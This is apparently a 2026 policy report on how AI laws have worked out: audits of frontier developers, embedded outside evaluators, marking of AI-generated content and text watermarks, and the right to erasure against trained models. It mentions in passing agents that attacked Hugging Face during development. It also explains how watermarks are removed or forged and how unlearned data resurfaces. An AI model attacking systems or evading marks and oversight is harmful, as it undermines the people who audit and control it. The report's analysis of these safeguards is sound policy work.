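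The audit mostly covers procedure. The law requires a company to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets the company choose them. A company that set its thresholds far too high could still get a clean report by following its framework. The same section also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to examine some claims too. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which can guide how they gather evidence but not how they judge whether a filter against biological misuse is good enough.

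Illinois gives auditors more access than most evaluators have had. They can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, although the company can require them to read these on its premises without taking notes. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies required to have audits have annual revenue just above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2% of their annual revenue.

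California's SB 813, whose final text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants must propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the state is in effect asking auditors to help write the missing standard. No company has to hire one of these organizations, but the law offers an incentive. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If courts give these audits a lot of weight, companies will want them more, but a weak audit would also do more damage.

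The other Californian law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register from 2029 if they examine controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Under the text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at that company within the past 12 months. They must follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But California's law on frontier models requires no audit like the one in Illinois, so the state will have registered auditors and designated verifiers before it has a rule that makes a frontier developer hire either.

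The accord's wording is even weaker. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator who will assess whether controls "are operating as intended", which lets the company decide what the controls are meant to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

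CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They could hire auditors a month before those standards exist. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but an auditor who helps write a company's controls would later be checking its own work, which AB 1405 forbids for the audits it covers.

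### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught them. Many risks also depend on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place it runs.

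In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

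Anthropic has not settled who should pay evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms in a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. This would remove one conflict of interest but limit the work to what donors will fund.

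OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If he is right on both points, the accord requires much less than Altman pledged.

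Even auditors with generous access need staff who are willing to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

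There is still no settled answer to what these evaluators should certify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and the evaluator try to verify or falsify them. This suits current science because an outsider can often show that a claim is false without being able to measure overall safety. But it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. A company that claims only to monitor "most" internal use is hard to prove wrong, so someone other than the developer would have to decide which claims it must make.

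### Audits before standards

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing on an earlier draft. According to Citizen Portal's report of the hearing, the Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage poor audits and breed distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill at the same hearing and compared AI audits with financial ones, saying that businesses would not work without audited financial statements.

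An auditor who approves a company's accounts certifies only that they present its finances fairly, not that the company is a good investment. Investors find that useful, and an auditor who checked an AI laboratory's claims about its monitoring could be useful in the same limited way. But accountants have detailed rules on matters such as when a sale counts as revenue, while AI auditors have no comparable rule on when a safeguard is adequate, so two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree.

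The market could make this worse, because a company that can choose among auditors with different methods has a reason to pick a lenient or cheap one, and its customers may not know the difference. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues for rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could gain from such rules, but the problem they describe is real.

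A small audit can mislead even when its methods are sound. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will only have time to examine part of what it does. Suppose a company breaks its own rules in 1% of cases. Auditors who check 100 cases chosen at random have about a 37% chance of finding no violations, and if they check 300, the chance falls to about 5%. Auditors can calculate and report this risk when they check whether a company followed its own rules, but nobody can do the same for a verdict that a model is safe.

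Supporters of early audits can point to New York, where the law produced some material to learn from. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for a company that sells auditing software, collected audits conducted under the law. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identifies good practice and lists problems with the law's metrics and data for other cities and states to avoid. They could do this partly because the law made employers publish results, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only 19 published audits in the first six months.

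Early audits are therefore more likely to lead to standards if other people can read them. Illinois requires a published report that describes the auditor's methods, and METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic. AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose what they could not check, which is a good protection against false assurance, but only to the company that hired them. The quoted terms of the accord provide for reports to a committee of the company's board and do not mention the public.

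## What happened when laws required marks on AI-generated content?

Engineers already had several ways to mark images, sound and text when China, the EU and California began to require marks on AI-generated content. These legislatures had more technical options than those that called for audits or capability tests. They still had to decide how much to require, since the marking tools work only some of the time.

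### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A visible label, such as a logo in the corner of an image or a notice under a video, shows people that AI made the content. People can read it without software, but it is easy to crop out.

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, so software can tell if anyone has altered the record. The best-known format, C2PA, comes from an industry coalition, and both AI companies and camera makers use it. But social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

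A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it may consist of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. It can survive copying that removes the metadata, but a reader needs the right detector, and the detector's result is a probability.

### What the laws require

| Law | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | A mark on content that users make or edit with the service, and a visible label where it could mislead the public |
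| China's labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible labels and a record in the file's metadata |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Machine-readable marks that software can detect, and visible labels on deepfakes and some published text |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Hidden marks in images, video and audio from large services, an optional visible label, and a free detection tool |

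The first Chinese rules required providers to use "technical measures to attach symbols" without affecting how people used the service (translation quoted by Reuel and colleagues). The 2025 measures are more specific. They require metadata, which any competent programmer can add, but only encourage watermarks, which are harder to implement. They also require platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata and label the content accordingly.

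California's law, like the European one, limits some of its requirements to what is technically feasible. It took effect in the same week as the European duty, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, but does not cover text.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has the most demanding requirements. Marks and detectors must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", though only "as far as this is technically feasible". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a reliable detector distinguishes a company's AI-generated content from other content under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after ordinary alterations or a deliberate attack. Interoperable solutions work across different companies' systems. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, concluded that no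 existing solution meets all four criteria, so without the feasibility qualifier the Act would have required something that nobody could provide.

Under the guidelines, a provider doesn't have to use a technique that nobody has developed or put on the market, or one that is still experimental. But it can't call a technique infeasible just because its own engineers can't build it. It must also update its marks as the state of the art improves, so its duty expands without the EU having to amend the law each time. The drawback is that authorities and providers will argue about what is feasible, and providers know more about their own systems.

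*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns this into instructions for companies that choose to sign it. It asks for at least two layers of marking on images, audio and video, normally signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Companies must offer a free detector for each kind of mark, but they may restrict the one for text watermarks to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because its results can mislead. Forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI in unmarked content, are optional because the experts did not consider them mature enough.

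The experts finished the code on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the marking duty began, and the guidelines followed on 20 July. Industry had asked for an extra 12 months, according to Mondaq (2026). The Commission proposed six and Parliament three, and they settled on four, which gave systems already on the market until 2 December. New systems had to comply from August. The EU was therefore much stricter about marking than about its high-risk rules, which it postponed by at least a year for everyone.

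### Finding a pattern in 200 words

A language model can hide a mark in plain text through its choice of words, without adding anything to the text. The model picks each word (strictly, each token) from a list of likely candidates, and often several would do equally well. In one simple scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which half of the vocabulary counts as "marked" at each step, and the generator favours marked words. The division keeps changing, so readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can reconstruct it and count the marked words.

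A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will use marked words about half the time. For a text of 200 words:

expected number = 200 × 0.5 = 100

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.07

If the detector finds 140 marked words, that is 40 more than expected. The z-score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations, is then 40/7.07, or 5.7. Fewer than one human text in 100 million would score that high by chance.

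If someone edits the text so that only 120 marked words remain, the z-score falls to 2.8. A detector that flagged every text with a score at least this high would wrongly flag about 2,300 of every million human texts, by the usual normal approximation. A university that used it to check 100,000 honest essays would accuse about 230 students. Raising the cut-off to 5 would prevent nearly all these accusations, but the edited text would then pass as human.

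A text's length affects its z-score as much as editing does. If 35 words in a 50-word text are marked, the share is 70%, the same as 140 in 200, but the z-score is only 2.8. An 800-word text with a 60% share, like the edited one above, scores 5.7. This is why the European code exempts very short texts.

Anthropic's Claude models use a related method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark instead derives this number from the key and the preceding words, without favouring half the vocabulary. The choice therefore still looks random to anyone without the key.

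Some critics objected that influencing the choice of words must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). She was defending her own code, but Google DeepMind has stronger evidence. It gave some users of its Gemini chatbot watermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference in how often they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. This is evidence against a large loss of quality, though there could still be a small effect on, say, poetry.

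### What a watermark can survive

A text watermark works only where the model could have chosen different words. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good answer, so the watermark can't affect it. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry weaker watermarks than essays. If Claude only corrects the grammar in someone's letter, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely but a full rewrite will, and that it is debatable whether the rewritten text is still AI-generated. This is a fair point about authorship, but an invented news story is still false after a rewrite removes its watermark.

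Computer scientists have also proved that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attacker. They assume that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original, and can keep making changes that preserve quality until the result could be almost any good version. These assumptions are plausible for ordinary prose, but less plausible for specialised work that few people can judge. The proof doesn't show that removing a watermark is cheap or easy, so watermarks may still identify AI-generated content from everyone who doesn't try to remove them.

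The proof changes what "technically feasible" means in Article 50. The duty will expand when someone builds a missing tool, but if the proof's assumptions hold, nobody can build a watermark that resists every attack. Authorities will then have to decide how much resistance is enough to comply.

There is not yet a common way to measure how robust a mark is. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the code lets companies rely on their own documented tests, which authorities can review. An inspector can easily check whether a company's images carry a mark, but a finding that the mark is robust enough will depend largely on which tests the company chose.

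Forged marks are a separate problem. Reuel and colleagues warned in 2024 that people could easily remove or imitate watermarks in some media. A false watermark on a genuine photograph could make real evidence look AI-generated. Signed metadata is harder to forge because a forger would need the company's private key.

### Who marks their content

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators before the European duty applied. They made at least two images with each, including one from a prompt that plainly asked for a deepfake, then checked for marks using detection software and the companies' documentation. They found machine-readable marks for 19 systems (38%), though five of these marked only some images. Nine systems could add a visible label, but users could avoid it in five of them, in some cases by paying.

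Large developers were much more likely to mark images. Eight of the ten systems whose companies had built their own models did so, compared with 11 of the other 40. Most of the 40 ran on someone else's model, and marks often failed to carry over from the model to the product. For example, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used a public watermarking tool in some of their models, but the researchers could not find its mark in many products built on those models. The researchers may have missed secret watermarks that had no public detector, and they counted some marks mentioned only in companies' documentation.

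By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the European code, and 103 of them had signed its section for providers (European Commission, 2026). The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but not Stability AI, Midjourney or xAI, three companies that had marked images in the 2025 test. The law still binds those three, and they must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark content at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

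A signature is weaker evidence of progress than a detected mark. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, but that total includes videos whose creators declared their use of AI, and it doesn't show how many AI-generated videos TikTok missed. Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection software, so anyone could repeat the 50-system test now that the grace period is over. That would measure what the law has achieved much better than signatures or TikTok's total.

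### What changed because of the law

Some companies marked AI-generated content before they had to, so the law doesn't fully explain why they did it. Meta announced its approach to labelling such content in February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). Google had its SynthID watermark before the European requirement took effect.

Text is a clearer case. In 2022, the researcher Scott Aaronson proposed the family of methods that Anthropic now uses, and Google DeepMind published its version in 2024. Anthropic announced its watermark only in August 2026, and says it did so to comply with the AI Act. A usable technique had therefore existed for some time, but the company had lacked a sufficient reason to adopt it. Providers have a commercial reason to hold back, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, because they often want to offer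 customers content without signs of AI.

The effect also reaches beyond Europe, because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region and is applying it worldwide. It is adding watermarks to its older models over several months, but in mid-August it was still working out the details of a detection service. Under the Commission's guidelines, detection is half of the duty, and marks without a detector don't comply.

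The mandates have given companies more reason to agree on formats. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to images, and Google has promoted the same standard. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, says that Google works with other developers, including Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI, to promote trust across platforms. Watermarks are harder to share than metadata because even companies that use the same method will have different keys. Anthropic's detector can therefore recognise only Claude's text.

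Someone who finds a suspicious document may therefore have to try one company's detector after another. This takes time and increases the number of false alarms. If each of ten detectors wrongly flags 0.23% of human texts, as in the example above, and their errors are independent, a human text has about a 2.3% chance of being flagged by at least one. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, according to CEPIC. They can adopt a common standard that sends each query to the right detector, or put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

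There is less evidence that the laws have improved the techniques. The code encourages signatories to fund research and develop benchmarks, and the Commission planned task forces on the subject from September 2026. But the method behind Claude's watermark dates from before the duty applied.

### Honest users and dishonest ones

Marks help most when the people who make and share content don't want to hide its origin. Even then, a mark doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word, even if a person wrote the original. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could put an AI signature on their own press releases this way.

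European law doesn't require a visible label on every such text. Barnes & Thornburg explain that the duty generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest, and that it doesn't apply if someone legally responsible for the publication has genuinely reviewed the text. A human-written press release that Claude translated and an editor checked could therefore contain a watermark but need no label. A platform that automatically labelled all watermarked text "made by AI" would mislead readers about honest work like this.

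Dishonest users can avoid the system more easily. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights controls the software that runs the model, including any step that adds a mark. The Act does not exempt open-source systems from the marking duty, but the duty falls on whoever provides a system, and the authorities have to find that person. The Act's labelling rules don't apply to someone who runs a model for purely personal purposes. A fraudster acting for profit may be covered but is unlikely to comply. China's 2025 measures forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels, which gives the authorities grounds to punish offenders but doesn't help them identify an unlabelled fake.

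Many providers are also hard for European authorities to reach. Of the 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues chose from search results and an app store, only three had a provider listed in an EU country. The Act covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU, but fining the unknown maker of a small app is much harder than fining a company with European offices and customers.

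For these reasons, a missing mark is poor evidence that content is genuine. Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 images, of which 200 are AI-generated. If 150 of those 200 carry a mark, 50 of the 850 unmarked images are AI-generated. That is about 6%, compared with 20% of all the images. But if most of the 200 come from people who want to deceive the newspaper, perhaps only 20 carry a mark, and about 18% of the unmarked images are AI-generated.

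The newspaper could instead ask for proof that a picture is genuine, since some cameras attach signed C2PA records to their photographs. This is a more promising use of the technique, because an honest photographer has good reason to keep the record. But if a witness photographed an event with an old phone that doesn't attach these records, the newspaper would have to check the picture some other way.

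## What happened when the right to erasure met trained models?

Legislators wrote the content-marking rules with generative AI in mind, but the right to erasure is older and assumes a different kind of technology. It comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 17 lets people require a company to delete their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when the company no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn consent, or the company has used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims and some research.

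A shop that receives an erasure request can delete the customer's row from its database, then search again to check that it is gone. The developer of a trained language model can't do the same, because no weight belongs to a single person. During training, each sentence about a person slightly changes a vast number of weights, and sentences about other people then change the same weights again. The model may still be able to recite the person's phone number, especially if it appeared many times in the training data.

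Deleting the whole model would remove the number, but the model also learned from the data of thousands of other people. For that reason, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, consider it extreme to read Article 17 as requiring deletion of the model. They add that whether and how the article applies to trained models is still open to debate.

### Whether a model contains personal data

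In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that the language model inside a chatbot stores no personal data, so there is nothing in it to erase. It accepted that the chatbot can still produce personal data. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes its reasoning that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals". Under this view, people's data rights can't relate to the model itself, as IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?* explains. People could still ask for the deletion of a system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

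The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, disagreed five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate, but treats the way a machine encodes information as irrelevant if someone can still get the information out. This is the stronger argument, because a compressed file can hold personal data even though it contains no readable names.

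Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training set is "insignificant", whether by extracting it directly from the model or through queries. The test covers any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. National authorities are to decide case by case, and a company can't simply assert that its model is anonymous.

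This test is hard to pass, because one person's retrievable phone number could be enough to fail it. A company that tries to extract data and gets nothing has shown only that its own methods don't work. The result can also go out of date, since the EDPB tells authorities to consider technological developments. A filter on a chatbot's answers would rarely be enough alone, because authorities should also consider what someone could extract with direct access to the model.

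Hamburg's data protection authority may have abandoned its view. Legal scholar Pesch (2025) cites two independent sources who say it explicitly did so at a Cologne court hearing on Meta's AI training. The authority in another German state, Baden-Württemberg, had already accepted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

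Courts in copyright cases have also disagreed about whether models contain copies of their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the photographs it was trained on. The two cases involved different models, and neither ruling decides what counts as personal data. A model can memorise one text and not another, so an authority handling an erasure request would need evidence about whether the model had memorised the requester's data.

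### Retraining all or part of a model

The surest way to remove someone's data is to delete it from the training set and train a new model from scratch, so that the new weights can't reflect it. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is extremely expensive for a large model, and thousands of people might ask for erasure. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could handle many requests in one training run, but people would then have to wait for the next run.

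Splitting the training data into separate parts, called shards, can reduce the cost. The developer trains one small model on each shard and combines their answers, for example by letting them vote. Each record affects only one of the small models, so the developer can delete the record and retrain that model alone. With 20 shards of equal size, one deletion means repeating 5% of the training. For several deletions at random, the expected share of shards affected is:

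share affected = 1 − (19/20)ⁿ, where n is the number of records deleted

| Records deleted | Share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The saving almost disappears by 100 deletions, unless the developer can predict which records people will want deleted and put them in the same shard. Even one request may be enough. If a woman's name appears on 50 web pages scattered at random across the shards, her request alone would affect about 92% of the shards. The developer could try to put all the pages about her in one shard, but many of those pages also mention other people.

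More shards would reduce the retraining but weaken the models. If a developer divides 15 trillion tokens among 20 models, each learns from 750 billion, and with 1,000 models, each learns from 15 billion. If each of the 20 models is as large as the original, the system also takes about 20 times as much computing to answer a question. The developer also has to choose this design before training. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply it to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

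Even exact removal may not prevent the harm a person is worried about. Suppose the woman wants to keep her illness private, and the developer retrains the model without any record about her. A user who tells the new model her age, address and other public details may still get a correct guess about her health, because the model learned from records of similar people. It may also produce her phone number by chance, since it has learned what phone numbers look like.

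### Adjusting the model or hiding its answers

Approximate machine unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of training a new one. A simple method trains the model in reverse on the unwanted records, so that it predicts them less well, while training it normally on other data to preserve its abilities. Some methods come with a mathematical proof that the result is close to a model retrained without those records. One kind of proof limits how much more or less likely any outcome can be with the adjusted model than with the retrained one. If the limit is 10%, an outcome with a 2% chance in the retrained model has at most a 2.2% chance in the adjusted one.

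Such a guarantee could satisfy a regulator, but Bogen and colleagues explain that nearly all these methods were designed for simpler models, such as image classifiers. The proofs also depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice. A method can still work reasonably well without its proof, but the developer then has to rely on tests.

Most methods that researchers now call "unlearning" for generative models only make unwanted answers less likely. Some alter the model, while others only filter its answers. Bogen and colleagues think these techniques are more like alignment training than data removal.

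A filter is much cheaper than retraining and can start working the same day, which matters to someone a chatbot is defaming. But the data stay in the model and become accessible again if the filter is removed. The filter also has to recognise the names it blocks, so the company must keep a list of people who asked to be forgotten. It may also block answers about other people with the same names.

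### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Testers usually check whether unlearning worked by asking the model about the material it was supposed to unlearn. For dangerous knowledge, researchers often compare the model's scores before and after unlearning on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber risks. For personal data, testers can also try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training set.

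After unlearning, a model should score about as well on questions about the erased records as a model never trained on them, and that score is seldom zero. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and an otherwise identical model trained without the records answers 30 correctly, slightly better than guessing. An unlearning method that lowers the first model's score to 31 seems to have worked. But if a little more training on unrelated text raises the score back to 75, most of the information was still in the weights and the method had only suppressed it.

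Researchers have repeatedly found that supposedly erased material can return after further training, and even after developers compress the weights to save memory. Both are routine steps in preparing a model for use, so a model could pass an unlearning test and the data could still return before customers receive it. If a user puts the missing information in a prompt, the model also behaves as if it had never been removed.

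Unlearning can also remove too much. A model that loses one set of facts may answer seemingly unrelated questions differently, so testers have to check what it was meant to keep as well. They usually have no retrained model to compare it with, because developers use approximate methods to avoid the cost of retraining.

These tests can show that a method has failed, but passing them doesn't prove that the data are gone. If an authority had to confirm erasure from a large model, it could therefore check retraining much more easily than an adjustment to the existing model, because it could inspect the new training set.

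### What regulators did

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. To get the order lifted, OpenAI had to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it could not yet correct inaccuracies. It gave people ways to request erasure and to object to the use of their data for training, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. If OpenAI couldn't correct a fact in the model's weights, it probably couldn't delete it from them either, so "erasure" likely meant blocking answers.

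The privacy group noyb challenged this kind of solution. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection* describes a complaint that noyb filed in Austria in April 2024 on behalf of its founder, Max Schrems, after ChatGPT gave false information about him and OpenAI did not correct it. According to noyb, OpenAI could block answers that named Schrems, but this would have blocked all information about him, not just the false information.

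Noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing two of his children. ChatGPT had since begun searching the internet for information about people and no longer repeated the story. Noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. A search function or filter may have solved the man's problem if the law only requires OpenAI to hide the data, but not if it requires OpenAI to remove it.

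American regulators have avoided this question by ordering companies to delete whole models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC obtained a similar order the next year against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from a weight-loss app for children. These orders punished unlawful business practices and did not enforce an individual right to erasure.

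Deleting a whole model requires only a record of which models a company built from which data, not an unlearning method. Deletion was a realistic penalty for these companies, which had misused data for specialised products. But deleting a large language model in response to one person's request would take it away from everyone who uses it.

The European Data Protection Board says that an authority can order a company to erase the part of a dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The authority has to act proportionately, and can consider what is technically and financially feasible and whether the company could retrain the model instead. The lack of an unlearning technique therefore affects which remedy an authority chooses, but doesn't stop it from acting.

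### Ireland's work before training

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads much of the EU's supervision of them. On 24 September 2026, the DPC published a report on its work with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. According to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission's 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026), the regulator's recurring concerns included transparency, data minimisation and the right to object, but not the right to erasure.

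In these cases, the DPC tried to keep data out of models in the first place. Meta paused its plan to train a language model on users' data in 2024 after the DPC raised concerns about its legal basis, notices and objection form. Meta returned the next year with more filtering and de-identification, and the DPC found no reason to intervene further at that time. Another company agreed to exclude posts from before 2014, because people writing then could not have expected this use of their words. At a third company, a fault had prevented potentially 7.7 million mobile users from opting out of training. The company fixed it and promised not to train on data it had collected in the meantime.

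The DPC was tougher with X, which refused to stop using personal data to train its Grok model. The DPC went to the High Court in August 2024, and X then agreed to stop the processing and delete the affected datasets. Deleting a dataset keeps it out of future models but doesn't change the weights of models already trained on it.

Legal 500's *DPC AI Insights Report* (2026) says that nine AI launches were delayed or cancelled between 2021 and 2025 after the Data Protection Commission (DPC) became involved, and that two leading technology companies were still under formal inquiry over personal data and their AI models. One inquiry concerns Grok's training on public posts, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. A decision could clarify what a company must do about a model it has already trained unlawfully.

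The DPC's approach makes technical sense, because a company can still find and delete a record before training. But it helps only people who learn about the training in time. Someone who discovers years later that a chatbot gives out their address can object to its use in training the next model, but that doesn't remove it from the current one.

### Erasure in practice

Enforcing the right is difficult even without AI, and better unlearning methods would not help someone whose request a company ignores. In 2025, 32 European authorities examined how companies handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations responded. Irish Legal News' *‘Right to be forgotten’ not yet fully implemented across Europe* reports that nine of the authorities opened or continued formal investigations. Erasure accounted for 17% of complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that year, or about 520.

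For trained models, the right to erasure has mostly become two weaker protections. People can object before training, and afterwards they can ask a company to suppress answers about them. The EDPB has not formally accepted suppression as erasure. It lists output filters and unlearning among the extra measures that can help a company justify its use of personal data, and warns against confusing these with what the GDPR already requires. But a company that can't remove one person's data cheaply has a strong incentive to offer a filter instead, and an authority may find it disproportionate to demand a new model.

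The right to erasure did draw researchers to the problem of removing data from trained models. Bogen and colleagues trace the use of machine unlearning for GDPR compliance to around 2016, although a method for removing data from a simpler type of model had existed for more than a decade by then. Researchers later developed exact methods such as sharding and came to better understand why these are hard to use on large models. But much of the research on generative models has since moved to suppression, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance.

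The EU may soon make it easier to use personal data for training. According to LBC's *Tánaiste calls for 'balance' in privacy and AI advancement*, the European Commission has proposed easing the rules for companies that claim a "legitimate interest" in developing AI. Schrems calls the plan "digital expropriation". The EU's member states have agreed their position on the wider package, Arthur Cox reports, but the package is not yet law. If more training becomes lawful, fewer people will be able to demand erasure on the ground that a company used their data unlawfully. People could still object to the training, but an objection made after training would again require removing their data from the weights.

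## What happened when laws required explanations of automated decisions?

Some parts of the GDPR require a company only to explain what a trained model did, while a request for erasure may require it to change the model. American lenders have had a similar duty to explain since 1976, when scoring systems were usually tables of points that a clerk could add up. Companies now use models that even their own engineers can't follow in detail, so they often rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. Researchers have found several ways these explanations can mislead.

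### What the laws demand

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit and some other adverse decisions | The specific main reasons |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

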